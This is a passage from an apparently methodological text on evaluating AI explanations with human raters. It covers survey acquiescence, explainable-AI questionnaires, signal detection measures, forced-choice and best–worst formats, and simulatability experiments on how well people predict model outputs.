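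Saris and colleagues compared the formats in the European Social Survey, which interviews representative samples across Europe. In one experiment, people in 14 countries said how often doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". About an hour later, one randomly assigned group said how far they agreed that doctors *usually* do this, and another said how far they agreed that doctors *rarely* do.

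Because people answered in more than one format, the researchers could estimate how much of the variation in answers came from people's opinions, how much from the format and how much from random error. In the table, validity means only the share of the non-random variation that comes from opinion. Quality is the share of all variation that comes from opinion.

| Format of the question about discussing treatment | Reliability | Validity | Quality |
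|---|---|---|---|
| Item-specific | .74 | 1.00 | .74 |
| Agree/disagree, "usually" | .59 | .62 | .37 |
| Agree/disagree, "rarely" | .46 | .41 | .20 |

The format accounted for 38% to 59% of the non-random variation in answers to the agree/disagree statements. Acquiescence probably contributed, though other habits of answering could have the same effect. A question about whether doctors treat patients as equals gave similar results. Given these figures, answers to the two "usually" statements would correlate at about .2 even if the opinions behind them were unrelated. Similarly, a study that measures satisfaction and trust with agree/disagree statements will probably find some correlation between the two that comes only from the format.

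The item-specific format failed on one question, whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. Its quality was .21, against .48 for the agree/disagree version with "usually". Saris and colleagues think people didn't know what doctors keep from them. Raters are in much the same position when researchers ask what a model left out of its explanation, and better answer options won't give them the missing knowledge.

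In another experiment, on working conditions in ten countries, the statements came first and the item-specific questions later. The item-specific questions still did better, with an average quality of .76 to .82 against .58 to .64, so their advantage doesn't depend on coming first. The answers to the statements ranged from "not at all true" to "very true". The statements were less reliable, but there was almost no effect of format, so acquiescence can't explain every advantage of item-specific questions. The results in Belgium were the opposite, and some earlier studies had also favoured agree/disagree statements. Even so, the American National Election Study has adopted item-specific answers, as Lelkes and Weiss (2015) note in *Much ado about acquiescence*.

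An item-specific question about an AI explanation might be "How much of the model's reason for this decision does the explanation give?", with answers from "none of it" to "all of it". Raters then have no statement to agree with, but they still have to guess what the model's reason was.

### Questionnaires about explanations

Most questionnaires written for AI explanations use neither remedy. The best known is probably the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, part of a larger set of measures by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023). All eight of its statements favour the explanation, for example by calling it satisfying or sufficiently detailed. Experts reviewed the statements, and the team tested the scale in pilot studies. Hein and colleagues object that the scale rewards completeness, although users don't always want a complete explanation.

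Hoffman and colleagues treat satisfaction separately from users' mental models (their picture of how the system works) and from how well people and AI perform together. A researcher who uses only the satisfaction scale leaves out the measures that could reveal that users misunderstand the system.

Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, wanted to measure a user's whole exchange with an AI system, which may include several explanations. Thirteen experts judged which of 32 candidate statements were relevant, and 18 remained, all positively worded. Then 238 people watched a good or a deliberately poor exchange with a course adviser or a welfare service. The poor versions had less varied explanations that didn't suit the user's questions or knowledge.

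Good exchanges averaged 71 points out of 90 and poor ones 58, so the scale distinguishes between them. But answering "neutral" to all 18 statements gives a score of 54, so even the poor exchanges were rated slightly favourably on average. The poor exchanges may have been less bad than the researchers intended, or people may have been inclined to agree. Reversed statements would have helped to separate these possibilities.

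The 18 answers were also highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of .96. Alpha approaches 1 when people who score high on one statement also score high on the others. Acquiescence raises alpha because someone who agrees with everything answers every statement the same way, so a high value isn't necessarily the sign of quality that researchers usually take it to be.

Some of the statements would penalise accurate explanations even if respondents had no tendency to agree. An accurate explanation of a faulty model should score low on the statement that the information showed that the AI system performs well. An explanation that reveals something surprising should score low on the statement that the experience matched the user's expectations. LIME's highlights of "Posting" and "Host" would score low on both.

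In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) developed a scale to measure how understandable the features used in explanations are. A feature is a piece of input data, such as a loan applicant's debt. They had 1,440 people each rate three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring, and used half of the sample to find the factors and the other half to confirm them. The scale has eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones, all worded so that agreement raises the score.

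Rossberg and colleagues define understanding as the ability to explain something adequately to another person, but they never asked anyone to explain a feature. People only agreed or disagreed with claims such as "I know what this feature measures". Rozenblit and Keil's work on zips and flush toilets gives reason to doubt such claims. Three of the statements are not about understanding, including the claim that it is fair for the feature to influence the outcome.

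The team suggests that developers could use the scores to choose which features an explanation mentions. They acknowledge the danger that an explanation limited to easily understood features may leave out some that influenced the model's output, which would make it more plausible but less accurate.

| Questionnaire | Statements | Reversed | How researchers tested it | Compared accurate with inaccurate explanations? |
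|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | 8 | 0 | Expert review and pilot studies | No |
| XEQ scale | 18 | 0 | 13 experts; 238 people who saw good or poor exchanges | No |
| Trust scale by Jian and colleagues | 12 | 5 | 1,485 people who saw AI behave well and badly | No |
| Trust scale by Hoffman and colleagues | 8 | 1 | The same 1,485 people | No |
| Feature Understandability Scale | 8 or 9 | 0 | 1,440 people who rated input features | No |

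The test of the trust scales came closest to comparing ratings with known facts, because the researchers had decided in advance which AI deserved trust. On Jian and colleagues' scale, trust in the chatbot fell from 4.57 to 2.00 when it got simple facts wrong. But anyone could see those errors, while raters often can't tell from reading a false explanation of a model's computation that it is false.

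A balanced questionnaire isn't enough to measure an explanation's accuracy. A rater who believes a false explanation will agree that it shows why the model made its decision and disagree with the opposite statement. Both answers count as high ratings once the second is reverse-scored. Balancing doesn't correct this error because the rater is sincerely mistaken.

### What the questionnaires are good for

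These scales can measure how people experience an explanation. Hein and colleagues' scales record how transparent a product seems and how transparent people want it to be. The first 191 participants rated their washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot on both. A designer can use the gap between the two ratings to see where people want more information or already have more than they want. Hein and colleagues say the scales can't determine whether a technology is actually transparent. To find that out, they say, researchers need to ask questions about what users know.

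Comparisons between groups need more care because some groups may agree more readily than others. Wijekoon and colleagues imagine an insurance company whose sales staff give its AI system lower scores than customers do, which leads a manager to add another kind of explanation for the staff. The staff may well need one, but if customers are more inclined to defer to the company, they could give higher scores to the same experience. A few reversed statements or item-specific questions would help the manager tell whether the gap comes from different experiences or from different tendencies to agree.

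## Is forced choice better than a rating scale?

Researchers can also deal with raters' tendency to agree by using a forced choice, which has no statement to agree with. The rater must pick one of two or more options, such as two explanations of the same model output, even if they would approve of both.

Forced choice removes the tendency to agree, and people's choices are usually more consistent than their ratings. But the choices can measure accuracy only if the question has a right answer. Signal detection theory, which was developed to describe how well an observer tells a signal from noise, helps explain why.

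### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose raters see explanations one at a time, half true of the model and half false, and say yes or no to each. A yes to a true explanation is a hit, and a yes to a false one is a false alarm. The hit rate and the false alarm rate together summarize all the answers, since the raters said no to the rest.

The theory assumes that each explanation gives the rater some amount of evidence that it is true. This amount follows one bell curve for true explanations and another for false ones. True explanations give more evidence on average, but the curves overlap, so the rater makes mistakes. The rater says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

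Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The calculation uses the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The hit rate is the share of the "true" curve above the criterion, so z(hit rate) is the distance from the criterion up to the centre of that curve. In the same way, z(false alarm rate) is the distance from the criterion up to the centre of the "false" curve. The difference between them no longer depends on the criterion:

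d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

A second formula gives the position of the criterion, measured from the midpoint between the two curves:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A negative c means that the rater says yes readily, and a positive c means that the rater is hard to convince. Here are two raters who judge the same explanations:

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts true explanations | 90% | 60% |
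| Accepts false explanations | 70% | 30% |
| z(hit rate) | 1.28 | 0.25 |
| z(false alarm rate) | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Criterion c | −0.90 | 0.14 |
| Approves overall | 80% | 45% |
| Answers correctly | 60% | 65% |

Rater A approves nearly twice as many explanations as rater B, yet they tell true explanations from false ones equally well. If each had judged a different explanation method, rater A's method would have looked much better only because rater A approves more readily. Even the share of correct answers is misleading, because rater A's low threshold for approval lowers accuracy somewhat without affecting sensitivity.

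In *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, Huang and Ferreira (2020) apply the method to judgments of whether a sentence sounds acceptable. Some people are reluctant to reject any sentence, while others reject whatever sounds slightly odd. Huang and Ferreira point out that the usual significance tests do not account for this systematic difference. Their answer key comes from linguistic theory, which predicts which sentences are acceptable, whereas the key for explanations has to come from the model.

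The same person's criterion can also change. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that observers can adjust it to the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms. A study that pays raters for each true explanation they find, but doesn't penalize them for accepting false ones, will therefore get more yeses. Telling raters that about half the explanations are false may reduce the number of yeses.

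The value of z is infinite when a rate is 0% or 100%, which often happens when each rater sees few items. The log-linear correction avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of items. A rater who accepts 20 out of 20 true explanations then gets a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6%. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* uses this correction for false alarm rates of zero. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives formulas for three common kinds of task.

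### Choosing between a true and a false explanation

Now suppose the rater sees one true and one false explanation together and has to say which is true. The evidence for the true one has an average of d′, the evidence for the false one has an average of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The rater picks whichever has more evidence, so the answer is correct when the difference is positive. The difference has an average of d′. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, because the variances of independent quantities add up, so its standard deviation is √2. This gives

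proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. Rater A should answer correctly 70% of the time and rater B 71%. The criterion has dropped out, so the two raters now look as similar as they are. A rater with a d′ of 0 would score 50%, and a rater with a d′ of 1 would score 76%.

The result assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, that the evidence for one explanation does not depend on the other, and that the rater gives both full attention and favours neither side. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, checked such assumptions for perception tasks in which one stimulus follows another. They reanalysed 17 experiments from three laboratories and found little evidence that such choices are unbiased. The predicted relation with √2 also failed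 in their own experiment. Reading an explanation takes longer than seeing a flash of light, so memory and fatigue probably add further complications. Researchers can still report the proportion correct, but they shouldn't use the formula to compare a yes/no study with a two-option study.

Ratings can also measure sensitivity if the researcher knows which explanations are true. The researcher can count how often a true explanation is rated higher than a false one, as Steyvers and colleagues did with people's confidence in AI answers. Adding a point to all of a rater's scores doesn't change this count, unless some scores are already at the top of the scale. So much of the benefit that people credit to forced choice comes from knowing which explanations are true.

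### "Which is true?" and "Which is better?"

Many studies ask raters which of two explanations is better. This also removes the tendency to agree, but researchers have no correct answer to check the choices against, and raters can still prefer an explanation because it is well written.

Suppose raters have a d′ of 0.76 and the false explanation reads more smoothly. If they mistake the smoothness for one extra standard deviation of evidence, the true explanation trails by 0.24 standard deviations, and they choose it only 43% of the time. A researcher who knows which explanation is true, and asked raters to pick it, can see that they did worse than chance. But if the researcher doesn't know and asked which explanation is better, they will report that the false one was preferred 57% of the time and may conclude that it is better.

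With an answer key, the researcher can also balance the pairs so that the effect of polish mostly cancels out. If the true explanation is the more polished one in half of the pairs, raters choose it 89% of the time in those pairs and 43% of the time in the others. The average is 66%, close to the 70% they would score if both explanations were equally polished.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared forced choice with checklist scoring in an experiment with 51 lawyers. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by asking it for excellent, good or intermediate work. For some tasks, the lawyers scored each document against a detailed checklist written by legal experts. For others, they chose the better of two documents. The choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the checklist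 scores, and a choice took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for scoring.

But the excellent document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite the worse document to be longer than the excellent one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these revised pairs. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the rewrite.

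If length helps a document as much as it hurts its rival, two equations separate length (*L*) from everything else (*Q*), in percentage points:

50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

The solution is *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so length is associated with about two thirds of the advantage over guessing. With length balanced, the lawyers would have picked the excellent document 57% of the time. That is not much better than the checklist's result, though length may have improved that result too. Yang and colleagues caution that a longer legal document may contain more useful analysis, so not all of *L* is bias. The estimate of *Q* is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 13.2.

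Unlike these lawyers, who could read everything they needed to judge, raters of AI explanations can't look inside the model. Each item therefore has to include evidence for checking the explanations, even when raters are choosing which one is true. This could be the model's outputs on several inputs or, if the explanations describe a unit, texts with that unit's recorded activations.

### Side and order

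Raters may favour the option on the left, or the one they read last. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011), which reanalyses published perception experiments, calls such order effects strong and prevalent. AI models have the same problem when they act as judges. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), the answer in the first position had an average advantage of 8.6 points, which was 1.23 times the median difference that the comparisons were meant to detect. Such a bias can reverse a result unless each pair appears in both orders.

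In a choice with a right answer, the researcher can measure the bias. Suppose a rater with a d′ of 0.76 adds half a standard deviation of evidence to whatever is on the left. This rater answers correctly 81% of the time when the true explanation is on the left and 57% when it is on the right. If the true explanation is always on the left, the study overstates the rater's ability. If the sides are balanced, the average is 69%, almost the same as without bias. The researcher can recover d′ itself by treating "left" as a yes:

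d′ = [z(share of "left" answers when the true one is on the left) − z(share of "left" answers when it is on the right)] / √2

Here the two shares are 81% and 43%, and the formula gives 0.76 again.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of human preferences for text and audio, recommends continuous ratings for audio because listeners tend to favour what they heard last. A researcher can subtract this order effect from a rating but not from a single forced choice, although balancing the order removes it from an average over many choices.

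García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana trace part of the bias to indecision. In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (2017), they assume that people sometimes can't tell which option is right and then guess, favoring one side. Two-option data can't distinguish this from a bias that affects every answer, although the two accounts give different estimates of sensitivity. They propose adding a third answer, "can't tell", which made the estimates more accurate in their simulations. Early perception researchers used this third answer widely until signal detection theory displaced it.

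The drawback of the third answer is that raters again need a criterion, this time for how sure they must be before choosing one of the other two. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares formats for judging aesthetics. Some of its annotators never declared a tie, while others declared ties in up to 25.7% of pairs, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. When a question has a right answer, researchers could let raters say that they can't tell and then ask them to guess anyway. Researchers can then calculate the proportion correct from all the answers, including guesses, and count the "can't tell" responses to see how many answers were guesses.

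### From choices to scores

When a study compares several explanations, researchers usually want a score for each one. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model much like the one above. Each item has a value on a line, raters perceive it with some error, and they choose whichever item seems higher at that moment. With equal and independent errors, item A, with value *a*, beats item B, with value *b*, with probability

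P(A beats B) = Φ((*a* − *b*)/√2)

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described a model that replaces the bell curve with a simpler formula:

P(A beats B) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

A computer finds the values that make the observed choices most likely. The two models seldom differ much. If raters prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, both predict that they will prefer A to C about 78% of the time.

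Both models assume that all the options can be placed on a single scale. But raters may judge different pairs by different qualities, and so prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of values on one scale can fit those preferences. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found inconsistencies of this kind in 7.6% to 10.8% of cases when two AI models did the judging.

The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten explanations to 4,950 for a hundred. Best–worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed in 1991, yields more comparisons per answer. Raters see several items at once, typically four, and pick the best and the worst. In an example from *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017), a rater who sees items A, B, C and D picks A as the best and D as the worst. A then beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D, so two answers settle five of the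 six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

An item's score is the share of times raters chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. If an explanation appears in eight sets and raters choose it as best five times and as worst once, it scores 5/8 − 1/8 = 0.5.

Scores from forced choices show how explanations compare, but not how good each one is. Adding 10 to every value in Thurstone's or Bradley and Terry's model changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the differences between values. An explanation method that beats its rival 90% of the time may still be wrong about the model most of the time, if the rival is worse. Raters who think both explanations are useless can't say so.

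Forced choice can also make a trivial difference look like a real one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI models scored pairs of answers on a ten-point scale. The average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points, and neither difference was significant. When the same models had to pick a winner, they did, but they often picked the other answer when asked again. With enough human raters, a consistent but tiny preference would also produce a clear ranking.

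Researchers can restore some of the missing information by adding explanations of known quality to the comparisons, such as an empty explanation and one built to be accurate. A new method that barely beats the empty explanation is poor, regardless of how it ranks against other methods.

### Experiments that compare the formats

Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, ran three pairs of experiments on computer-written text: weather forecasts, descriptions of pictured faces and furniture, and Wikipedia introductions in which a system had chosen how to refer to people. One group rated single texts. Another group saw two texts and moved a slider towards the one they preferred, moving it further if the preference was stronger. The table reports agreement as Kendall's W, which is 1 if all raters rank the systems in the same order and 0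 if there is no agreement.

| Texts and quality judged | Agreement: ratings | Agreement: comparisons | Significant differences: ratings | Significant differences: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, clarity | .54 | .72 | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
| Wikipedia, fluency | .76 | .73 | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Weather, clarity | .50 | .63 | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 |
| Weather, readability | .53 | .54 | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 |
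| Pictures, clarity | .47 | .57 | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Pictures, fluency | .68 | .65 | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 |

Comparisons helped most with clarity, which raters seem to find harder to score than fluency. The larger number of significant differences is weaker evidence for comparisons than it would be with equal numbers of trials, because they used 2.5 times as many trials for the weather forecasts and 3.5 times as many for the pictures. Only the Wikipedia experiments used equal numbers, and in those, comparisons did better on clarity and slightly worse on fluency. Belz and Kow suggest that the fluency result may have arisen because these experiments compared each system only with the human original.

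In the picture experiment, raters scored on a slider between "worst" and "best" with no numbers on it. They used it so differently that the choice of rater explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of system. That effect almost disappeared in the comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* reports a similar problem on a five-point scale. Annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the combined share of 1s and 5s they gave ranged from 10% to 81%.

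Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best–worst scaling with a rating scale, using the same number of answers for each. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were, either on a nine-point scale or by choosing the most positive and most negative of four. The researchers randomly split each format's answers into two halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was .98 for best–worst scaling and .95 for the rating scale. Best–worst scaling reached .95 with 30% as many answers.

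The formats differed much more on difficult phrases. For positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was .79 with best–worst scaling and .17 with ratings. When workers rated the same term twice, their two scores differed in 37% of cases. Explanations of AI are surely harder to judge than short phrases, so best–worst scaling may help even more there. But people must read four items for each best–worst answer, which is slow when the items are paragraphs.

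In *RankME* (2018), Novikova and colleagues looked at another possible cause of poor ratings. Crowd workers judged 300 sentences that three systems had written from structured data. Some used a six-point scale. Others gave each sentence a number relative to a reference sentence, so that a sentence twice as good got twice the number. A third method, RankME, used the same relative scoring but showed workers the competing sentences side by side. The researchers also varied whether workers judged naturalness, informativeness and overall quality together or in separate tasks.

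| Reliability of ratings of | Six-point scale, together | Six-point scale, separately | RankME, together | RankME, separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | .07 | .12 | .11 | .42 |
| Overall quality | .02 | .41 | .10 | .68 |
| Informativeness | .93 | .78 | .72 | .82 |

Side-by-side judgement helped most when workers judged one thing at a time. Separate tasks also kept one judgement from influencing another. On the six-point scale, the correlation between naturalness and quality was .54 when workers judged them together and −.01 when they judged them separately. Workers didn't see the data in the separate naturalness task, so the facts couldn't distract them. Researchers who want to measure both fluency and accuracy could easily copy this design.

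Comparisons were also more consistent than ratings in most of the more recent studies. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged image captions faster and agreed more when they compared captions than when they rated them. All of this evidence concerns reliability and doesn't establish that comparisons are more valid.

Tripathi and colleagues found that direct comparisons can be less valid than separate scores, at least when AI models are the judges. They rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. The judges then switched their preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored each answer separately. In another test, the judges assessed only whether answers followed formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair followed all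 of them. Separate scores produced ties for 85% to 93% of the pairs, but judges making direct comparisons declared ties for only 2% to 7%, even though ties were allowed.

Separate scores may change less often than forced choices because two equally correct answers side by side leave judges only style to choose by. This seems likelier than judges failing to notice differences when they score answers separately, since they still identified answers that broke an instruction, even when the researchers had made those answers more assertive. People may well choose by style too, though ratings don't protect them from irrelevant material either. Weisberg and colleagues found that mentioning the brain made empty explanations more appealing in both formats.

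### Which format suits which question

| What the researcher wants to know | Suitable format | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Can people tell true explanations from false ones? | Choice between a true and a false explanation, with evidence to check them against | Balance side, length and polish between true and false |
| Do people accept false explanations? | Yes or no to one explanation at a time | Include true and false ones, and report d′ and c |
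| Which of a few explanations do people prefer? | Choice between two | Show both orders and offer a tie |
| How do many short explanations rank? | Best–worst scaling | Add items of known quality |
| How satisfied are people with an explanation? | Item-specific rating | Ask about one quality at a time |

A study may need more than one format. In *REFLEX*, Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025) had people score fact-checking explanations one at a time to compare their system with others. To compare versions of their own system, they asked people which of two explanations was more misleading. Direct comparison is useful for finding small differences, but it can't show whether any version is good enough to use.

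Studies should use yes/no questions more often, because outside a study people usually see only one explanation. Rater A picks the true explanation 70% of the time when it is shown next to a false one. But a loan officer with the same criterion, reading one explanation at a time, would accept 70% of the false ones.

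## Can people use an explanation to predict the model?

To score a study in which people choose between a true and a false explanation, researchers must know which one is true, and for most AI models nobody does. Simulatability tests avoid this problem because researchers only need to check whether an explanation improves people's predictions of the model's outputs.

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input, such as another loan application. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual test, people think of a change to the input that would alter the output. Later researchers have usually changed the input themselves, for instance by halving the applicant's debt, and asked people to predict the new output.

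### An experiment from 2020

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests on two small neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each was right a little over 80% of the time. The 32 participants, all students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses.

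Each test covered one of five explanation methods. LIME listed the words or facts with the largest weights. Anchor gave a rule that nearly guaranteed the output, such as the presence of the word "bittersweet". The prototype method showed the stored example that the network scored as most similar to the input. The decision boundary method showed a series of small edits that would flip the output. A composite explanation combined all four.

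In the forward test, people studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input. They did this once without an explanation of the original output and once with one.

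The experiment was the first to combine four controls:

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| People predict outputs for different inputs from the ones explained | The explanation gives away the answer, as LIME's would because it includes an estimate of the output |
| People first make predictions without explanations | Researchers credit the explanations with what people already knew or had learned from the examples |
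| The model is right on half of the inputs and wrong on the other half | People score well by guessing the true label |
| People must answer every item | A narrow explanation looks good because people answer only where it applies |

If a rule covers one input in ten and people may skip the rest without losing points, they can score nearly 100% while knowing nothing about how the model handles the other nine.

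### Guessing the true label

Suppose the model chooses between two labels and is right with probability *m*. A rater ignores the model, tries to work out the true label, and succeeds with probability *h*. If their mistakes are unrelated, the rater matches the model when both are right or both are wrong:

share of correct predictions = *hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*)

| How often the rater finds the true label | Score if the model is right 90% of the time | Score if the model is right 50% of the time |
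|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 50% |
| 95% | 86% | 50% |

A rater who knows nothing about the model can therefore score 86%. Comparing scores with and without explanations doesn't solve the problem, because an explanation that contains useful facts about the subject could raise *h* from 80% to 95%, and the score by 12 points, even if it described the model incorrectly. When the model is wrong on half of the items, knowing the true label doesn't help raters predict the model's answers.

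A balanced test contains far more model errors than people would meet in normal use, so its scores don't show how well they would predict the model there. In counterfactual tests, people can also guess that the output won't change, so Hase and Bansal chose edits that changed it half the time.

### What the explanations added

The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added to people's scores, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The last two columns regroup the answers from the first two by type of test.

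| Method | Reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.25 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.53 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
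| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only LIME on census records and the prototype method in counterfactual tests had effects clearly different from zero. Even these two results are uncertain, since among twenty comparisons about one would pass the usual significance test by chance. The other methods may still have helped, because with margins of error of about 10 points, the experiment would usually have missed a gain of 5.

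Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) also object, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, that everyone made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the improvement. In the forward test, people had also studied the 16 examples twice by the end. Giving each condition to different people avoids this, but it takes more participants because some people are better at the task than others.

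Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". In the counterfactual test on reviews, people's predictions were not clearly more accurate for explanations they rated 5 than for those they rated 4 (the 95% interval for the difference was −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points). The result for census records was almost the same.

This is weak evidence that ratings and usefulness are unrelated. If each extra rating point went with 5.2 more points of correctness, explanations rated 6 would go with about 21 more points of correctness than explanations rated 2. The data fit a link that strong about as well as they fit a modest link in the opposite direction. Hase and Bansal say they haven't shown that there is no association.

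### Learning how a model behaves

Colin and colleagues tested heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. Across three tasks, 1,150 crowd workers studied examples in three rounds and predicted the classifier's outputs for new images after each round. They saw no heatmaps while predicting, so the maps couldn't reveal the answer. One group studied maps that marked whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of the classifier. This control shows whether any coloured map would help, perhaps by making people pay more attention.

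In the first task, the classifier used the background to tell wolves from huskies. People who had studied heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM correctly predicted 82% of its outputs, compared with 62% for people without heatmaps and 59% for people with the irrelevant maps. In the second task, which involved two families of leaves, the best method raised the score from 75% to 85%. No method helped in the third task, where the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

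Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which parts of an image influenced the classifier but not which features of those parts mattered. In the wolf task, knowing that the background mattered was nearly enough to predict the classifier's output. But a heatmap that marks a fox's ears doesn't show whether their width or their shape affected the classification. The researchers also found that heatmaps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike, which fits this explanation.

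*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave 173 people a harder task. Classifiers had learned to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, which people do only slightly better than chance. Participants predicted a classifier's output and then edited the review to make the classifier less confident. During training they could watch its confidence change as they typed.

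No explanation improved people's predictions. For a classifier built on the language model BERT, people predicted 57% of outputs correctly without explanations and 56% with LIME. In the editing task, however, people without explanations flipped the classifier's output in 12% of test reviews. The figure was 32% for people who had trained with highlighted words and a list of 40 telltale words, both taken from a simpler model that imitated the classifier. LIME and integrated gradients gave no clear benefit in the test.

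Asking people to edit an input to change the model's output may be a more sensitive test than asking them to predict the output, because editing requires less knowledge. Someone who knows that "my family" makes a review look fake to the classifier can delete the phrase without knowing how the classifier weighs all the other words, which they would need to know to predict its output. Researchers who find no effect on prediction could therefore add an editing task before concluding that people learned nothing.

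### Recognising the model's choice

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, each with 50 people, on models that classify images. In one task, people saw the model's prediction and an explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. When the explanations were Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds, people accepted 72.4% of correct predictions and 67.2% of incorrect ones. These figures give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.15 and a criterion of −0.52, which means people barely distinguished correct predictions from incorrect ones and tended to accept both.

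This task tests whether explanations expose the model's mistakes, not whether the explanations are accurate. Another task in the same project comes closer to testing accuracy. People saw heatmaps for four possible bird species, without the names, and chose the one they thought the model had predicted. Hiding the names kept them from relying on what they knew about birds.

| Explanation | Found the model's choice when it was right | Found the model's choice when it was wrong |
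|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

People did better when the model was right, perhaps because they picked the heatmap that looked most sensible. BagNet chooses the species with the most strongly coloured heatmap overall, but people often couldn't tell which of the four similar heatmaps that was, even though all four were on the screen.

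### When a language model explains itself

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write about their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that penguins can't fly, the explanation is misleading, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

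For each explanation, language models wrote ten related yes/no questions. Crowd workers decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied, and the researchers compared that answer with the model's actual answer. The share of matches, which they call precision, was 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, depending on whether the model explained itself before or after answering.

The method detects bad explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%. But the design lacks two of the 2020 controls. The researchers didn't test people without explanations, so nobody knows how many answers people could have guessed anyway. People also didn't have to answer every question. In about four cases out of ten, they judged that the explanation implied no answer, and the researchers excluded those cases. If people had guessed in those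 cases and been right half the time, a precision of 80% would have become a score of about 68%.

Chen and colleagues partly address this with a second measure, generality, which is higher when an explanation helps to answer more varied questions. Researchers need to report both, because a model could achieve high precision with explanations that apply to almost nothing else.

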